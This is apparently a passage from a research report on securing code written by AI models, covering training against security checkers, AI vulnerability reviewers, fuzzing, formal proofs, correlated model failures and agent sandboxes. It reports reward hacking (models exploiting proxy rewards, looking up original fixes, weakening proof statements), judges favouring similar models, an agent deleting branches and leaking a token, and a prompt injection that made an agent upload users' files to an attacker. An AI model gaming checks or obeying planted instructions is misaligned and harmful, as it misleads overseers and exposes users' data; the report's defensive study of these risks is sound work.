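| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The last two rows are correct only if Le and colleagues list these results in the same order as the two rewards, which they imply but don't state.

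Every model improved on the reward it was trained on. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising late in training while its held-out results fell, which is the typical sign of proxy overoptimisation. The evidence is less clear for the larger model, whose lower scores with those two rewards could simply mean that it learned less from them.

FALCON's lead of 11.6 points over REAL at the larger size is about 19 tasks, and Le and colleagues repeated each training run three times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The result still calls for caution because the team was testing its own method against competitors, one of which, SecCodePRM, was built mainly for other purposes. The held-out tests also run the code, as FALCON does, which may favour a model trained on FALCON's verdicts. FALCON came out only in October 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated the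 results independently yet.

FALCON saves money by having an 8-billion-parameter model write all the probes before training and keeping them fixed. The model being trained could therefore learn to withstand only those attacks. During training, FALCON lowers the reward only when a crash or one of its rules confirms a violation. Unclear cases count as secure, because repeated false alarms would teach the model to add needless defences that break its programs. As a result, a vulnerable program that no probe exposes earns the full security reward.

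### Why a second weak checker did not help

Combining two checkers should help if they make different mistakes, because one may catch a flaw that the other misses. REAL and SecCodePRM together did no better than REAL alone, which suggests that their mistakes overlap. Both analyse code without running it, and SecCodePRM was trained partly on static analysers' labels. Nobody measured the overlap, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation.

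Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics for the simple case of J checkers whose errors all have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of two checkers with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) halves the error variance. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging two checkers still leaves 90% of the variance, and adding more similar checkers can't reduce it below 80%. Averaging doesn't remove the errors that the checkers share, and a model can exploit those. Comparing the checkers' scores won't reveal these errors either, because the checkers agree when they are all wrong in the same way.

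More attempts make this worse. Afrin and Shihab show that if a model writes K programs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the expected overstatement from these errors can grow as fast as √(log K). Going from ten attempts to a thousand raises this upper limit by about 73%.

FALCON probably makes a different kind of mistake. It misses flaws that its probes don't trigger, but an analyser that examines the code may still catch them. Conversely, a vulnerable program that satisfies REAL through its wording still fails a probe that exposes the flaw. Its average security score is then 0.5 instead of 1, so disguising the flaw helps much less.

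Experiments outside security had similar results. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five scoring models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially when the five had been trained separately from the start. But the model trained against them still amplified errors that all five shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of several evaluators at first got better at school mathematics, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score, a stricter rule than averaging, generally did worse than the alternatives.

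### Tests that run the code are proxies too

The closest evidence from a frontier developer concerns ordinary programming rather than security. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team compared ways of grading web pages during training. When the judge looked only at screenshots, or at screenshots and source code, the model raised its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge clicked through the running page, code length stayed stable and the model did better on new tasks. This supports FALCON's main idea in another field.

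Running the code did not end the problem, however. The Qwen Team also trained a model to fix bugs, with a reward for passing each project's tests. The model learned shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. The team then added a monitor that watched how the model worked and reduced the reward when it took a known shortcut. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
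|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitor appears to have made the model worse if all passes are counted together, and the improvement shows only when honest passes are separated from shortcuts. That improvement may be overstated, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify passes as honest. A model that had learned a shortcut the monitor did not detect would have scored well in both training and evaluation.

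Tests can also accept wrong answers even when the model has no access to the original fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that a single attempt per task found an incorrect solution that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from one widely used benchmark, and for 9 of 112 in another. Developers now take several precautions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each solution in a separate environment, deleting project history that could reveal the answer, and giving no reward when a second model detects cheating.

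The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves, so during training it had a reviewing model search recent attempts for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The equivalent for FALCON would be writing new probes as the model learns, which Le and colleagues leave to future work.

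## Can AI reviewers, attack tests and proofs catch what scanners miss?

A scanner misses the invoice page that never checks who is asking because every line in it is ordinary. A person who knows what an invoice is would see the problem, and a language model might too. Anthropic, OpenAI (Codex Security) and Google DeepMind (CodeMender) have built AI reviewers that search whole projects for flaws. A company can also attack its program with tests, or prove mathematically that certain failures can't happen. Any of these methods may find a flaw that matches no scanner rule, but a clean result means something different for each.

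### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the tools the company and about 50 partners used with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was then withholding the model from general release because attackers could misuse it. One tool maps the project and picks out the parts an attacker would most likely target, so the model examines those first. Another starts several subagents to scan the code, sorts what they find and writes reports.

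eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic on how an earlier model forms a suspicion. It looks through past fixes for similar bugs that nobody repaired, notices patterns that tend to cause trouble, or understands a piece of logic well enough to work out which input would break it. On the invoice website, such a model might notice that the page for editing an invoice checks the owner and the page for viewing one does not. A scanner could make that comparison only if someone had written a rule for this particular website.

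A suspected flaw still needs to be confirmed. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists before reporting it to the software's maintainers. Sometimes the model does much of this work itself. For wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, Mythos Preview built a working attack that could have let someone impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

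The last step is to patch the vulnerability. Claude Security, Anthropic's product for companies, scans a project and drafts patches. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, but it does not report how many of those patches were complete.

### Precise, with unknown recall

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 2026, six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

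| Verdict on findings the model rated high or critical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

A precision of about 91% is higher than the 52% and 67% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured for Semgrep and CodeQL, though they tested very different code. The 91% figure comes from the model's vendor, Anthropic, which doesn't explain how it chose which findings to check first. But outside firms did most of the checking, which makes the figure more credible than if Anthropic had checked all the findings itself. The model was less reliable at rating severity, which it overstated for more than a quarter of the findings.

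Anthropic doesn't report recall, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain. The only evidence is indirect. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 severe vulnerabilities that had survived decades of expert review and millions of hours of automated testing. Then Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried Mythos Preview on version 150 and fixed 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times the number Opus 4.6 had found in version 148. Unless most of the 271 were introduced after version 148, Opus 4.6 had missed many of them. The next model may well find many that Mythos Preview missed.

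Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Of the 530 severe bugs that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches by late May. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. A company reviewing its own agents' code has an easier job, because the team that receives the findings can also change the code.

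### Finding every flaw in a project

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how many flaws a reviewer leaves unfixed. In *SecProbe*, they planted several in a project and asked an agent to find and repair all of them without breaking anything.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna built the projects, planted the flaws and wrote attacks as hidden tests. An automatic check then rejected any project whose flaws the tests couldn't detect, or whose correct solution didn't get full marks. This produced 353 tasks in six programming languages, covering 151 CWE types. The projects are small, with a median of 1,009 lines in 28 files, and contain three to seven flaws each. The tested agent saw the specification and the code but not the locations of the flaws, and had up to two hours.

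Luo and colleagues tested nine models, using two programs to run them, and no model passed more than 30% of the tasks with either program. GLM-5.3 did best at 28.3%, followed by GPT-5.6-Sol at 26.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 24.9%. Two cheaper models scored below 12%.

The agents were better at repairing flaws than the pass rates suggest. A task counts as a failure if even one flaw remains, so an agent that repaired each flaw 73% of the time would clear a project with four flaws only 28% of the time, assuming its failures were independent. The partial scores also show progress. The vulnerable projects started with an average of 44.5 points out of 100, and Kimi-K3, the agent with the best average, raised that to 76.4. But an attacker often needs only one flaw, so the pass rate is the relevant measure for a company that wants to rely on a reviewer alone.

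SecProbe's results also explain how a model can find thousands of real vulnerabilities and still be a poor guarantee that code is secure. Project Glasswing counted the vulnerabilities a model found across 1,000 projects, whereas SecProbe penalised models for any they missed in each project. The two used different models, and SecProbe didn't include Mythos Preview or the GPT-6 series, which may do much better. Its pass rates also don't predict performance on ordinary code, because the projects are artificial and Luo and colleagues chose later tasks for how well they would distinguish between the tested agents.

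A reminder to write secure code had barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, so it is a little surprising that the model nearly matched GPT-5.6-Sol here. Looking for flaws in finished code may bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use while writing. If so, a separate review pass is worth having even when the same model does both jobs.

### Can a model check its own work?

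Asking a model whether its code is secure works poorly. GPT-4o often presented its flawed redirects as safe, and in Le and colleagues' repair experiment, having a model judge code by reading it produced no net gain. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, got better results from self-checking by having the model write its tests before the code.

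SecGent begins by searching the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses. Programming tasks seldom mention their security risks, so a model first generates a hypothetical insecure solution to use as the search query. On CWEval, the benchmark from the FALCON study, the relevant weakness was among the top five results for 89.1% of tasks, compared with 47.1% when the query was only the task's wording. A testing agent then writes one functional test and one security test. A coding agent writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries to repair it. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program does better on one test and no worse on the other.

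One task was to store user-supplied values in a web response header. With a plain prompt, all five of Qwen3-Coder-30B's attempts let an attacker add extra header lines. When the model was given the relevant weaknesses from the catalogue but no tests, four of five attempts were so strict that they rejected ordinary language settings. With SecGent, four of five attempts worked and were secure.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a joint pass rate of 92.1% with SecGent. Running the tests and repairing the code improved the rate by up to 6.7%, depending on the model, mainly by restoring lost functionality. This self-check was therefore more useful for repairing overcautious code than for catching vulnerabilities, and much of the security benefit probably came from showing the model the right weaknesses in advance.

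Le and colleagues had found no benefit from model-written tests on the same benchmark. SecGent's rule for discarding bad repairs might explain the difference, since it limits the damage from a wrong test, but the experiments also used different models. Both studies used short functions built around a known type of flaw, which is much easier to test for than a policy buried in a large project. We would need separate evidence on shared blind spots to know whether a reviewer from a different model family would catch more than the model that wrote the code.

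### A failed test is worth more than a clean run

A successful attack test produces an input that anyone can rerun, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. Someone should still check that the test attacked the real program and that the behaviour is unwanted, but those checks are enough to confirm the flaw.

Passing tests is much weaker evidence. Kimi-K3's importer passed its own checks with the unsafe parser in place. Even good attack tests miss flaws. A security expert examined 100 SecProbe patches that had passed the hidden tests and found that eight were incomplete repairs.

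Fuzzing improves the chance of finding a flaw by running far more tests than anyone could write. A fuzzer generates millions of inputs, feeds them to the program and checks for crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmer said must always hold). It needs a small program, called a fuzz test, to pass each input to the right part of the code. It does not need a policy, because crashes are almost always unwanted.

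A little arithmetic shows how far a clean run goes. If a random input triggers a failure with probability p, then the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a program fails on three in a million random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 5% chance of all passing. So after a million clean runs, the failure rate for such inputs is probably below three in a million. This suggests that accidental failures will be rare, but attackers don't choose inputs at random. If a flaw appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a random input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it, while an attacker who has read the code can supply the value on the first try. Modern fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the program, which helps a lot but doesn't remove the problem.

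Fuzzing also fails on the invoice page, but for a different reason. The page responds normally and shows a valid invoice to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. AI review therefore seems most useful for logic bugs, where fuzzing is weakest. These bugs are also the hardest to confirm, because there is no crash and someone has to decide whether the behaviour was intended.

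### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every input. Someone writes a precise statement about the program, called a specification, and a person or a model writes a proof that the statement is true. A small program called a kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so a mistaken proof doesn't mislead a team the way a reviewer's confident mistake can. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because a model whose proof is rejected has to try again.

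The obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

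The project turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, each of them roughly like this:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. All these libraries were already in Google's continuous fuzzing programme, so the bugs are good evidence that a clean fuzzing record can be a poor guide to whether code is safe.

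The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that seL4's proof, which covers roughly 8,700 lines of C, shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The new work rules out memory errors for all inputs up to a size limit, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Even so, this is a lot more than any scanner or fuzzer can do.

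The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a computer that runs a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover flaws that depend on several threads running at once, on libraries loaded while the program runs, or on faulty hardware. It also excludes uses of the library that the fuzz tests don't cover.

Others are extending proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that cover more than crashes. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal as it runs on Arm processors, including forward secrecy,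 which keeps old messages private even if someone later steals a user's keys.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Where the specification came from |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code does what its specification requires | Experts, over several years |
| 123 libraries | 239 entry points never crash on inputs under 64 MB | Existing fuzz tests |
| Signal's library | Secrecy and authentication properties | An AI agent guided by people |

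The kernel checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of the Signal proofs, so nobody has to read them. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the processor's behaviour and what the library must do. If those lines are wrong, messages could be exposed even though the proof is valid.

The label "formally verified" can also make a whole product sound safe when the proof covers only part of it. Symbolic Software (2026) alleges six vulnerabilities in and around formally verified cryptographic libraries. This is one side's account of a dispute with the company that makes them, but the general risk is real. A buyer should ask which code the proof covers and what has been proved about it.

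### Someone still has to write the rule

Crashes are easy to write a specification for because the rule is the same for nearly every program. Cryptography is also well suited to proof because published standards describe what the code should compute. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that code meets such standards, even when it is so heavily optimised that it barely resembles them and testing and auditing are not enough.

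The invoice page has no standard. A first attempt at its rule might be:

If the page shows invoice n to user u, then u owns n.

A proof tool could work with that rule, but it is probably wrong, because the company's accountants also need to see invoices. A customer's colleagues may need to see them too, as may support staff while a complaint is open. Only the company can decide who should have access. If it proves that the page follows the first version of the rule, the page will be secure by that rule, but the accountants won't be able to use it.

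A model can draft the specification, but mistakes in the draft are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give a mathematical example in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. Similarly, if the specification for LocalAI's function assumed that every address already pointed inside the models folder, a tool could prove that the function never reads files outside it, even though users could still read the server's system files.

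A company also can't safely leave the checking of specifications to another model. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by other models. They also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove, which is another case of the overoptimisation problem, with the agent exploiting the specification. DeepMind's system guards against this by accepting a proof only if it matches a previously approved specification.

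Testing can expose some of these mistakes. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the exceptions were known edge cases. The invoice page has no trusted version to compare against. A model could infer the rule from the website's other pages, but if those pages also lack the check, it may conclude that invoices are public.

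## Do models and their checkers miss the same flaws?

All six models that Wu and colleagues tested left the same check out of LocalAI's function. If one of them had written the function and another had reviewed it, the reviewer might well have accepted the code, since it would have left out the same check. Two layers that each catch half of all flaws will together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones. Failure correlation is the tendency of two layers to miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

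### Some flaws are hard for everyone

For any two layers A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses) + covariance

The product is the chance that both layers miss a flaw if they fail independently. The covariance corrects for any dependence between them. It is positive when a miss by A makes a miss by B more likely and negative when it makes a miss by B less likely.

Engineers studied this problem long before language models, through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why keeping the teams apart doesn't make their programs fail independently.

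Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For an input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. A variance is never negative, so double failures are at least that common, and exactly that common only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

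Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A flaw that is hard for one team may then be easy for the other, so the covariance between the two teams' difficulties replaces the variance, and this covariance can be negative. The table below uses invented figures to show both results for security checkers. Half the flaws are type 1 and half are type 2.

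| Share of flaws missed | Type 1 | Type 2 | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Checker B, similar to A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Checker C, different from A | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Both A and B | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Both A and C | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If these checkers missed flaws independently, any two of them would both miss 16% of flaws. A and B share far more misses than that, and A and C share far fewer, although all three have the same recall.

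### Twenty-seven programs and sixteen railway faults

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes the best-known test with human programmers. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification. They were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests.

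Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be about 126, calculated from the paper's test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of those tests too. If those two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

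About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students remembered only one of the two angles at which they do. Ambiguities in the specification didn't cause the shared faults, because Knight and Leveson had used an earlier experiment to remove them. They caution that their result concerns one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. They conclude that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

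Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same theory to checkers, which is closer to the question here. They used an experiment with two railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. In it, 27 students read the code and 36 others ran the programs to test them. The table gives the share of faults a pair of students would be expected to miss.

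| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, a reader and a tester together missed fewer faults than they would have if their misses were independent. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Even in the first program, where the misses were slightly correlated, a mixed pair did better than two people using the same method. These results were calculated from how often students missed each fault, not measured on actual pairs, and sixteen faults is a small sample. Still, they fit what Le and colleagues found when they trained models on two checkers at once. Combining two checkers that read code didn't help, but adding one that runs the program did.

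### How often six models fail together

The Last Secure Code Benchmark makes it possible to measure failure correlation between current models, because all six attempted the same 450 tasks. A model secures a task if its code both works and passes the security tests. Claude Fable 5 secured 113 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol secured 111. If their successes were independent, they would share about

113 × 111 / 450 ≈ 28 tasks

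They shared 62. Seen from the other side, both failed on 288 tasks, when independence predicts 254. To compare such figures between pairs of models, it helps to turn the covariance into a correlation, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together:

correlation = covariance / √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

Here p and q are the two models' success rates, 25.1% and 24.7%. The covariance is 0.076 and the correlation is about 0.41. GPT-5.6-Sol secured 55% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 secured, but only 15% of the rest.

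The pattern is even clearer for all six models. The middle column comes from Wu and colleagues, and the last column is calculated as if each model kept its own success rate but succeeded independently of the others.

| Models that secured the task | Tasks | Tasks expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 107 |
| 1 | 62 | 174 |
| 2 | 35 | 118 |
| 3 | 22 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 |
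| 6 | 19 | 0 |

There are far too many tasks at both ends, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some tasks are much harder than others. A rough calculation from the two leading models' success rates on each type of flaw suggests that flaw type accounts for only about a tenth of their covariance, even though all the models are better at memory safety than at information exposure. Most of the covariance must come from differences between tasks with the same type of flaw. Memorizing the same code may be part of the reason, because both leading models often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability.

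A second model still adds a lot. GPT-5.6-Sol secured 49 tasks that Claude Fable 5 did not, so at least one of the two secured 162 tasks, 43% more than Claude Fable 5 alone. If their failures had been independent, GPT-5.6-Sol would have added 83 tasks. Including the other four models brings the total to 198.

Which model can help as a checker depends on the task. In the libheif task, only GPT-5.6-Sol left out the check for an empty list, so any of the other five models might have noticed the problem. Another task was to write a Java service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro safely passed the command's arguments as a list, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a single string into which a user could insert their own command. A review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have helped Kimi-K3, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's YAML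 importer didn't compile. No combination of the six would have helped with LocalAI. The same is true of 57 of the benchmark's 150 vulnerabilities, which no model avoided at any task size.

### Somebody has to pick the secure answer

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the total of 198 tasks depends on somebody being able to tell which of six programs is secure. They found the total from the results of the hidden tests, which a company wouldn't have.

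Suppose a company has both leading models write every program and then picks one. On 350 of the 450 tasks the choice makes no difference, because both programs succeed or both fail. On the other 100, exactly one is secure. Picking at random would yield about 112 secure programs, one fewer than using Claude Fable 5 every time. A checker that picked correctly three times out of four would yield 137. So most of the benefit of a second model depends on the quality of the checker.

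Voting is a poor substitute. Only 79 tasks were secured by at least four of the six models, so a system that adopted a practice only when most of the models followed it would do worse than five of the six models on their own. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (*Shape of Code*, 2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that models have made programs cheap to write. The lower cost removes an old objection, but it doesn't make the versions fail independently.

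Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice law questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A reviewer has an easier task than a voter in one respect, because it can find and explain a problem in the code and leave the writer to fix it. Wu and colleagues conclude from the overlap that a second model reviewing the first would catch more flaws. That seems plausible, but the six models in their study only wrote code and did not review each other's.

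### Reviewers from the same family

Several studies suggest that a reviewer should differ from the writer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

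This differs slightly from the benchmark's overlap. It shows that models make the same mistake when both are wrong, which could happen even if they were seldom wrong on the same questions. It still matters for review, because a reviewer that would have made the writer's mistake is likely to accept it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

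Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine models as judges of 39 others. They measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would predict, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

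Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If that trend has continued, switching to a better reviewer may help less than its test scores suggest. But the models in both studies are old, and the questions weren't about code. Leading models still fail together on security (the correlation between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol is 0.41), but without comparable figures for earlier models, we can't tell whether the problem is growing.

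*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without the specification can only compare the code with itself. This argument is strong, and it applies to any reviewer, including a person. The paper also argues that when the writer and the reviewer come from the same model family, the pair misses nearly as much as either would alone. That is a hypothesis, and there is some evidence against its extreme form. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when the same model did two separate reviews, 52.2% of the distinct defects found appeared in both, so each review found defects that the other missed.

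Extra findings are only useful if they are correct, however. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites evidence that model reviewers tend to overcorrect, so it counts the working programs a reviewer breaks separately from the broken ones it repairs. A company comparing reviewers should do the same. It makes sense to choose a reviewer from another model family, which costs little, and to give it the specification. But the company shouldn't multiply the two models' miss rates and treat the result as the remaining risk.

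### Flaws that pass the scanner

A scanner works so differently from a language model that one might expect its misses to be unrelated to the model's mistakes. Lunghi and colleagues' results allow a check. On their set of web applications, 41.0% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working programs were insecure, and the scanners missed 67.6% of those. The share of working programs that were insecure and raised no alert was therefore

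41.0% × 67.6% = 27.7%

This calculation doesn't assume independence, because the miss rate comes from the same model's insecure programs. A miss rate from elsewhere can be badly misleading. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because they trigger alerts, the scanners missed only 6.2% of the same model's insecure programs. Applying that rate to the web applications would give an estimate that 2.5% of the programs are insecure but missed, less than a tenth of the real figure.

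The scanners also raised so many false alarms that passing a scan meant very little. About 42% of the web applications with no alerts were insecure, a slightly higher share than among all the working applications.

Training a model on a scanner's results could increase the share of the model's remaining flaws that the scanner misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them insecure, and the scanner recognises 20 of the insecure ones. If training removes most of the flaws the scanner recognises and none of the others, the scanner will miss most of the programs that are still insecure.

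| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs that the scanner flags | 20 | 4 |
| Insecure programs that the scanner misses | 20 | 20 |
| Scanner's recall | 50% | 17% |

The model now writes 24 insecure programs instead of 40, but if the company already repaired everything the scanner flagged, 20 insecure programs ship in both cases. Training has reduced repair work without making the shipped code safer, and a company that still relies on the old recall figure of 50% will greatly overestimate how much the scanner catches.

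This is an inference, not a measured result. Lunghi and colleagues' experiments offer some support, because feedback removed alerts much more reliably than vulnerabilities, but the model received that feedback while writing and was not trained on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. However, training on a scanner's results might teach a model to think about security more generally, and so to avoid some flaws that the scanner can't recognise.

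A study would settle the question if it measured the same scanner's recall on a model's code before and after training, and attacked the running programs to determine which were insecure. Until someone does that, it is safer to train the model with one kind of checker and inspect the finished code with a different kind.

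## Can sandboxes and approval steps keep a coding agent within bounds?

Scanners, reviewers and proofs judge code. They would not have stopped Anthropic's agent from deleting remote branches or uploading an engineer's login token, because the harm was done as soon as each command ran. To prevent such harm, a company has to limit what commands can reach, decide which commands may run, or both.

### What a sandbox restricts

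When an agent runs a project's tests, a library they load may contain hidden code that looks for the developer's private keys and sends them to a stranger. The agent has made no obvious mistake, and nobody might notice. A sandbox can still prevent the theft because its limits apply to the command, whatever the agent intended.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code sandboxes the commands it runs. Before a command starts, Claude Code has the operating system restrict it, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The restrictions also apply to every program the command launches, including the tests and their libraries.

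- Files: a command can read files but can change only those in the project folder.
- Network: a command has no direct internet connection. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved addresses and asks the user about new ones.
- Credentials: the safest place for a password or key is outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited credential. When it uploads code, a proxy checks that credential and the destination branch, then adds the real GitHub token itself.

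The file and network limits depend on each other. The hidden code could read the private keys and send them away if network access were unrestricted. Without file limits, it could alter something that an unrestricted program runs later and reach the internet through that program. OpenAI's Codex agent keeps its own settings and the project's version history read-only even inside the project folder, presumably for this reason.

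A sandbox does not make the code an agent delivers secure. Kimi-K3's sandbox had no effect on the flaw in the model's YAML importer, because the sandbox's limits no longer apply once the code runs on a live server.

### How data left a working sandbox

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes security failures, including one in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs commands in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The machine has to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside report showed that instructions planted in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on its approved list.

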